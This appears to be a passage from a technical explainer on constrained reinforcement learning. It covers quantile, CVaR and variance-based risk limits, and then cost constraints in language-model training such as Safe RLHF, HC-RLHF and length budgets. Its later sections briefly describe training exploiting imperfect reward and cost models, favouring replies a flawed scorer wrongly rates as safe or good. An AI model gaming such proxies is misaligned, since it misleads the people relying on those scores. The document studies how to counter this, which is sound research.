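The paper estimates ∇F(q) from recorded runs by adding up ∇log π over the runs that cost at most q. It leaves out the density f, which is hard to estimate, because f is positive and affects only the length of the gradient. It estimates q with a running average of the quantiles of successive batches. The update should make runs with costs below the quantile more likely, but the printed formula has the opposite sign, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.

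The TQPO method also changes the multiplier's step size. Suppose the limit is 15, early policies have a cost quantile of 60, and increases and decreases use the same step size. At each update, the multiplier then rises by 45 times the step size, but it can later fall by at most 15 times the step size, because the quantile can't go below zero. The multiplier therefore overshoots, and the policy stays too cautious for a long time. TQPO "tilts" the step sizes according to how often recent quantiles have been below the limit. When almost all of them have been above the limit, decreases use a step size roughly ten times as large as increases.

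Li, Ruan and Geng used three Safety Gym tasks in which a robot must reach goals without collisions, with a limit of 15 per episode. An ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO kept its average cost near 15, but fewer than 70 per cent of its episodes stayed within 15. They also compared TQPO with QCPO, an earlier method that approximates the quantile by adding a correction to the expected cost. The table shows the average return, with the share of episodes within the limit in brackets:

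| Task and required share | QCPO | TQPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, 90% | 8.6 (92%) | 16.1 (89%) |
| Fixed obstacles, 95% | 2.1 (97%) | 14.2 (95%) |
| Random goals, 90% | 10.0 (91%) | 14.4 (90%) |
| Random goals, 95% | 3.5 (97%) | 12.5 (94%) |
| Moving obstacles, 90% | 0.33 (92%) | 0.77 (90%) |
| Moving obstacles, 95% | −1.43 (94%) | −0.66 (93%) |

TQPO achieved higher returns on every task, partly because it used more of the allowed risk. It fell one or two percentage points short of the required share in three of the six cases, so the paper's claim that it fully meets the constraints is slightly too strong. Much of the gain came from the tilt, without which the return was only 5.26 with random goals at 95 per cent. Raising the required share from 90 to 95 per cent reduced TQPO's return by about 12 per cent with fixed obstacles and 13 per cent with random goals.

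### Averaging the worst runs

CVaR has a formula that avoids sorting the runs:

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[ max(0, C − η) ] / ε }

The best η is the 1 − ε quantile. For the risky policy with ε = 0.05, this quantile is 0, and the formula gives 0 + 2/0.05 = 40.

For a fixed η, the learner can track how much of η remains as part of the state and penalise any overshoot at the end of the run. Chow and colleagues use this to restore a Bellman equation for the penalised problem. Their actor-critic method also has to learn η, so it updates the critic fastest, then η, then the policy, and the multiplier slowest. They prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy. In an advertisement recommendation problem, they report that the constraint kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target.

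When runs have no end, the overshoot never appears as an immediate cost in this Bellman equation, so each sweep only discounts the next state's value. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that the only bounded solution of the original equation, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, is therefore zero everywhere. Sweeps from a bounded first guess approach zero instead of the correct values. The paper proposes a transformed equation that works with bounded functions.

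CVaR also uses data inefficiently: with ε = 0.05 and 100 runs per batch, only about five runs affect the tail part of the gradient. Sootla and colleagues tried CVaR with ε = 0.01 as a substitute for an almost-sure limit. It failed on a robot-arm task and did fairly well on the Safety Gym tasks, but could still leave many runs over budget.

### Using only the mean and variance

Cantelli's inequality bounds the tail without the full distribution. If C has mean μ and variance σ², then for any x > 0

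P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²).

For the machine at p = 5/9, the mean cost is 2 and the second-moment equation gives a variance of 0.447. The probability of a cost of 3 or more is therefore at most 0.447/1.447 ≈ 0.31. The actual probability is about 0.07. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution with this mean and variance.

This looseness lowers the achievable reward. Suppose at most 5 per cent of runs may have a cost of 3 or more. The coin-tossing policy meets this requirement, since only about 4 per cent of its runs reach that cost, and it earns 12.24. Cantelli's inequality guarantees the requirement only for p up to about 0.17, where the policy earns 10.89. Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, guarantees it only if J_C is at most 0.15, and the machine would then earn 10.18.

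Tangri and Calliess build the inequality into CPO in a method they call Canary. It requires the mean to be at most ℓ and

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

At ε = 0.02, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. Any policy that meets this condition also meets the CVaR constraint, and any policy that meets the CVaR constraint meets the chance constraint.

In return, Canary needs fewer runs when ε is small. Estimating a 2 per cent rate of bad runs by counting them takes about 4,900 runs if the standard error is to be a tenth of the rate, and lower rates take more. The data needed for CVaR also grow in proportion to 1/ε. Every run with a non-zero cost helps to estimate the mean and variance, so the number of runs Canary needs depends on how common such runs are, not on ε. The advantage disappears if almost all runs have zero cost.

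Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with ε = 0.02 and 30 seeds on three tasks: an ant with limited energy, Point Goal, and a small grid of ice to cross. They compared it with CPO using a count of bad runs, and with a CVaR version of CPO:

| Task | Measure | Canary | CPO with count | CVaR version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, limit 150 | Bad runs | 0.2% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| | Seeds within 2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
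| | Reward | 81 | 203 | 123 |
| Point Goal, limit 100 | Bad runs | 1.1% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| | Seeds within 2% | 87% | 0% | 87% |
| | Reward | 4.0 | 12.1 | 6.4 |
| Ice grid, limit 5.5 | Bad runs | 1.6% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| | Seeds within 2% | 87% | 7% | 53% |
| | Reward | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Canary was the most reliable overall, but it earned less reward than both alternatives on every task. On Point Goal, the CVaR version was equally reliable and had a higher average reward, though results varied too much between seeds to be sure of the difference in reward. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 1,321 on the ant task and broke the limit in 69 per cent of runs.

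The experiments support Canary's practical value more than its theory. On the ant task and Point Goal, every seed ended up violating the Cantelli condition, and any that met the 2 per cent limit did so only because the inequality is so loose. A version of CPO's worst-case bound also applies to Canary, but it becomes infinite without discounting, and the experiments used undiscounted costs.

Assuming a normal distribution instead would have been much less cautious and would have underestimated the rate of bad runs. On the ant task, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance predicts about one bad run in a billion, but the measured rate was about two million times higher.

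### When no cost is acceptable

If costs are never negative, an expected limit of zero is equivalent to an almost-sure limit of zero. With this limit, the learner doesn't need to include a budget in the state or know the distribution of C, but training becomes difficult, as CPO's long recovery phases showed. SB-TRPO, the method of Wagner and colleagues, uses its safety bias to avoid a separate recovery phase.

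It calculates one trust-region step for reward and another for cost, then mixes them with just enough weight on the cost step to achieve a set fraction of the cost reduction that step would give alone. The safety bias is that fraction. Suppose the reward step would raise the predicted cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With a safety bias of 0.75, the update must lower the predicted cost by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the cost step gets a weight of 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83.

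Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table gives the safe reward, with the share of episodes without cost in brackets. P3O is a variant of PPO whose cost penalty rises to a fixed maximum:

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | Lagrangian TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 (99%) | 0.96 (99%) | 11 (81%) | 7.1 (94%) |
| Point Push | 0.33 (79%) | −1.2 (77%) | −0.49 (78%) | 0.23 (78%) |
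| Car Push | 0.38 (71%) | −1.3 (93%) | −0.19 (89%) | 0.29 (76%) |
| Point Goal | 1.6 (68%) | −1.3 (86%) | 0.09 (79%) | −0.02 (64%) |
| Car Goal | 1.4 (66%) | −0.73 (82%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.36 (52%) |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 (100%) | 880 (100%) | 72 (60%) | 110 (98%) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 (98%) | −3.8 (99%) | 1.3 (33%) | 94 (88%) |

SB-TRPO combined safety with useful behaviour more consistently than the other methods, but it still incurred a cost in 21 to 34 per cent of episodes on the Push and Goal tasks. On Point Goal, its average cost was 18 per episode, within the benchmark's usual limit of 25. Since 68 per cent of those episodes had zero cost, the rest must have averaged about 56. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

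### Where an expected limit is the right choice

Some costs average out over many runs. If a company runs the machine 1,000 times at p = 5/9, the average cost per run has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so limiting the expected cost practically limits the company's total cost. Energy bills, delays and wear often average out in this way. Even the risky policy may be acceptable to an insurer with a million independent runs, though not to the owner of a single machine who would be ruined by a cost of 200.

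An expected limit can suit energy use in one problem but not in another. Wagner and colleagues list a robot that must finish before its battery runs out among the cases suited to expected limits, whereas Geibel used a battery as an example of where an expectation makes little sense. Geibel's view is more convincing for a single battery, because charge left over from one mission does not help a robot whose battery runs out on another. An expected limit does suit the electricity bill for a whole fleet of robots.

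Limits on expected cost are also much easier to work with. J_C is linear in the occupancy measure, so each limit adds one inequality to the linear program. By contrast, storing the remaining budget at 100 levels would turn a model with 1,000 states into one with 100,000. Estimating J_C with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 11 runs of the machine, while estimating a 2 per cent rate of bad runs equally well takes 4,900. An almost-sure limit may be impossible to meet if random events can cause a cost under every policy.

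All these constraints limit only the recorded cost, which may omit some of the harm. If a sensor misses one jam in five at random, a policy with a measured J_C of 2 has a true J_C of 2.5, and runs that appear to stay within an almost-sure budget can exceed it. If fast running also damages the operator's hearing but the cost function counts only jams, even a limit of zero jams does not limit the noise.

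## How are cost limits used in training language models?

Developers can't write a cost function that counts harmful text the way one can count a machine's jams, so they usually train a second model to score the text, and the limit applies to those scores. Other limits on language models apply to things that are easy to count, such as the length of a reply or the number of tool calls.

### Text generation as a constrained MDP

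A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to treat this as an MDP. The state is the text so far, each action adds the next token, and the language model is the policy. The transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the policy. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a cost function to this MDP and limits the expected cost value of the starting state.

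Reward and cost usually arrive once, at the last token, because the scoring models read the finished reply. With γ = 1, V_C of a partial reply is the expected cost of the finished one, and the Bellman equation becomes

V_C(text) = Σ_a π(a | text) V_C(text + a).

Suppose a harmful reply costs 1 and a harmless one costs 0. Replies to a certain prompt are harmful 30 per cent of the time if they begin with "Sure" and 1 per cent of the time if they begin with "Sorry". If the model begins with "Sure" 10 per cent of the time and otherwise with "Sorry", V_C at the prompt is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039. The cost advantage is 0.261 for "Sure" and −0.029 for "Sorry", so training can discourage the first risky token even though the cost comes much later.

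The cumulative cost of a single reply is therefore a sum with only one non-zero term, and J_C is the average score over prompts and replies. We could also treat the whole reply as one action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on people's preferences, traditionally takes this single-step view, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. If each token is a step, a discount factor below 1 would make little sense, because it would reduce the cost of a harmful reply as the reply got longer. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost would be about 60 per cent of the original for a reply of 50 tokens and less than 1 per cent for one of 500.

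### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, people choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score higher on the reward model. A single choice has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which often conflict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Safe RLHF* and made safety a constraint. They believed theirs was the first method to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. They started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that is weak by current standards.

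The annotators first marked each reply as safe or harmful. A reply was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and financial crime. The annotators then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69.0 per cent of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5 per cent of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

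The reward model R gives each reply y a score, and the probability that people find y more helpful than y′ is

σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The cost model C likewise learns to give the more harmful of two replies a higher score. However, comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change which reply C predicts is more harmful, but it would put every reply over the threshold. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained C to be positive for replies marked harmful and negative for replies marked safe. Zero is then the boundary between harmful and safe replies, and σ(C) estimates the probability that a reply is harmful.

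They wanted C to be at most zero for every reply, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. A single reply with a C of −3 has an estimated 4.7 per cent probability of being harmful.

Training was primal-dual, with PPO for the policy step and a multiplier step on a logarithmic scale:

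ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (average C − threshold)

The average is a moving average of recent cost-model scores. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ change more slowly when λ is small. With α = 0.04, an average score 2 above the threshold raises λ by about 8 per cent if λ is 1, but by only 0.8 per cent if λ is 0.1. If λ falls far during a safe period, it therefore recovers slowly. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that handle images as well as text.

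Like most RLHF methods, Safe RLHF also penalises the model at each token for drifting away from its starting version. Dai and colleagues put half of this penalty in the reward and half in the cost, and divided the combined objective by 1 + λ so that the weights on reward and cost sum to 1. If D is the total drift over a reply and β the weight of the penalty, the objective becomes

(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) D.

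The drift penalty therefore has the same weight whatever λ is.

They ran the procedure three times, collecting new labels and training new reward and cost models each time. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that made the current model produce harmful replies and added them to the training data. On the team's own test prompts, human labellers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's replies harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human judges also compared the models' replies in pairs. On the Elo scale, which converts such comparisons into ratings, helpfulness rose by 364 points and harmlessness by 238. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268.

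Because people judged the replies, these results do not depend on the cost model being right. But they combine the effects of the constraint and three rounds of new data. A comparison with fixed penalties isolates the multiplier better. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 preferred Safe RLHF's replies overall. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, while weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the learned multiplier. A finer search between those weights might have narrowed the gap. All the training used single replies, and Dai and colleagues left longer conversations to later work.

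### Constraints against over-optimised reward models

Reward models are imperfect, and training a language model to score too high on them can make its replies worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied this effect using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to keep each reward model's score from rising past the point where replies start to get worse, while training continues.

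Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the replies with other automatic measures of quality and diversity instead of human judgement. As training raised either reward, this evaluation score first rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score peaked a proxy point. The best combination of values for the two rewards differed from the two proxy points found separately, because the rewards are correlated.

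Their most successful version aimed to stay as close as possible to the original model while keeping each reward equal to its proxy point. An equality constraint needs a multiplier that can be negative, so that it can push the reward back down after an overshoot. This version scored better in evaluation than PPO with fixed weights, with the same number of preliminary tuning runs for both methods. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results.

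Maximising the rewards while keeping each one below its proxy point worked less well, probably because training was less stable. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the critics were inaccurate early in training, so the multipliers responded to violations that did not exist or did not respond to real ones. They replaced the critics' estimates with the rewards recorded in the rest of each episode.

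The method requires some access to the true objective to find the thresholds. Searching for them during a single training run reduced the computation but still required querying the evaluation score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a language model as the reward model, and again used a gold model to locate the proxy point. If people had to supply the true scores, each new reward model would need a new set of ratings.

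### Limits on response length

The length of a reply is a cumulative cost in the original sense, since every token adds 1. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the average length of replies to B tokens, rather than the length of each reply, so that an olympiad problem can take more tokens than simple arithmetic.

An ordinary Lagrangian would subtract λ(L − B)/B from the reward of a reply with L tokens. In practice, this pushed the model towards extremely short replies, because even a reply within the budget could gain by becoming shorter. LACONIC charges only for the excess:

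c = max(0, (L − B)/B).

With B = 2,000 and λ = 0.5, a correct reply of 3,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while correct replies of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens both score 1. The multiplier λ still depends on the average length of all replies, including the short ones. Liu and colleagues also cap λ so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one.

The policy step uses GRPO and standardises the combined score within each group of replies to the same prompt. If all the replies in a group are correct, their scores differ only in the term λc, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The policy step then favours shorter replies equally strongly for every positive λ. This is an extreme case of the distortion that led Girgis and colleagues to standardise reward and cost separately.

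Liu and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The table shows the share of correct first answers and the average length, averaged over four benchmarks. L1-Max builds a length target into the reward, and ThinkPrune shortens the model's reasoning in stages:

| Starting model | Method | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | none | 51.1% | 5,176 |
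| | GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| | L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| | ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| | LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | none | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| | GRPO | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| | ThinkPrune | 43.9% | 3,015 |
| | LACONIC, B = 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

LACONIC roughly halved the length of DeepScaleR's replies and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average reply length in the tests exceeded the budgets by 23 and 94 per cent. The budgets applied to the training problems, where replies were capped at about 4,000 tokens, while the tests used other problems and allowed up to 32,000 tokens. The average also depends heavily on the problems. After training, DeepScaleR averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH benchmark and 3,976 on the harder AIME problems.

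The theoretical guarantee on accuracy is weak. Liu and colleagues prove that penalizing only the excess lowers expected reward by at most B/L_max, where L_max is the maximum reply length. With B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000, this is half of the possible reward, though they note that the bound is often loose in practice.

Other methods set the limit differently. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) minimises length subject to a minimum level of performance, which suits a developer who knows what accuracy is acceptable but not how many tokens reaching it should take. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) applies a strict limit to every reply rather than to the average across replies.

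### Agents that act over many steps

An agent that searches the web, runs code or controls a robot incurs costs throughout its run, so the sum in J_C matters again. Suppose each of 30 tool calls has a 1 per cent chance of deleting a file the user needs. The expected number of these deletions is 0.3, and about 26 per cent of runs have at least one. The agent also cannot know what a tool will return, so the transitions are no longer deterministic, and the Bellman equation has to average over the tools' responses as well as the agent's choices.

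*CLAUSE* (2025) trains an agent that answers questions by exploring a graph of facts. It sets separate limits on the expected number of graph connections, interaction steps and tokens, each with its own multiplier. At the optimum, the token multiplier is the gain in accuracy from allowing one more token on average.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to models that control robots from images and instructions. It trains them in a learned simulation of the world and, like Girgis and colleagues, standardises reward and cost separately. Training in simulation avoids damage, but the multiplier does not respond to collisions that the simulation fails to predict.

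A fixed spending budget may require limiting the cost of every run. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a run zero reward if its tool calls cost more than the budget, however good the answer. The paper describes training an agent on this objective as impractical, because the agent can give a tool almost any text as input and the available tools keep changing. Its method leaves the language model unchanged and uses a learned model of the tools to plan within the budget at run time.

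### Average scores and real harm

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits the cost model's average score rather than the rate of harmful replies or the amount of harm. Scores can be negative, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones. If 80 per cent of replies score −5 and 20 per cent score +5, the average is −3, which meets the stricter threshold that Dai and colleagues used, even though one reply in five is almost certainly harmful according to the cost model. Markov's inequality cannot be used to bound the rate of high-cost replies here, because it requires costs that are never negative.

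A separate cost limit for each prompt would stop harmless prompts from offsetting dangerous ones, but safe replies to a prompt could still offset harmful replies to it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts with a limit on the cost of every possible reply, but relaxes it to a limit on expected cost because the strict version is hard to solve with neural networks.

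Safe RLHF also does not guarantee that the true average cost meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues address this with HC-RLHF, which sets aside some prompts for a final test. During training, it adds a safety margin based on the standard deviation of the costs. It then scores the trained model's replies to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on their average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

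For example, suppose 400 test replies have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 0.2, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the true average is about −0.17. This is below the limit of zero, so the model passes. With only 100 replies, the bound would be about +0.16 and the model would fail. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, apart from an approximation in the statistical test, the probability that the method returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most a chosen value. They report that it produced safe models with high probability when they trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

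The guarantee still applies to an average. If the costs in this example are roughly normally distributed, the model passes even though about 45 per cent of its replies score above zero. Chittepu and colleagues also train the cost model only on comparisons, without the term that Dai and colleagues used to set zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful replies, so their loss function does not determine what a limit of zero means.

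*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies a limit to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. This is therefore not a CMDP, but the constraint has a similar form. For each of 5,000 safe example replies, the method measures how much fine-tuning reduces the logarithm of the reply's probability. At most 5 per cent of the replies may have a reduction above 0.1, which makes a reply about 10 per cent less likely.

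Counting violations gives no useful gradient, so they replace the count with a smooth upper bound. With the settings in their main experiments, the condition becomes

average of max(0, reduction) ≤ 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

This is again a limit on an average, but improvements on some examples can no longer offset losses on others. Markov's inequality then guarantees the 5 per cent limit. The CVaR formula gives the stronger result that the worst 5 per cent of examples have an average reduction of at most 0.1. With random batches of examples, however, sampling errors can still cause violations.

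Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three ordinary tasks, after replacing half of the 1,000 training examples with harmful ones. They report that their method consistently did better than seven earlier defences. The constraint protects the probability of prewritten safe replies and does not directly limit what the model writes, so they also tested the models on 700 harmful prompts not used in training.

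Stricter statistics do not correct errors in the cost model. On test data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF, a cost model trained on the combined data correctly classified 85.8 per cent of replies as safe or harmful. If its errors are equally common for both kinds, it would flag about 160 of 1,000 replies when only 25 are harmful. It is therefore too inaccurate to measure a rate as low as the final model's 2.45 per cent. Training can make this worse by favouring replies that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, much as it favours actions whose cost a critic underestimates. Dai and colleagues partly countered this by collecting new labels and retraining the cost model in each round.

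The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends further checks of reward models with human judgements and adversarial prompts, and the same checks suit cost models. A high-confidence test can also use human labels instead of model scores. If people find no harmful replies in an independent sample of 299, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful replies is below 1 per cent. This holds only if the labels are correct and users send prompts like those in the test.
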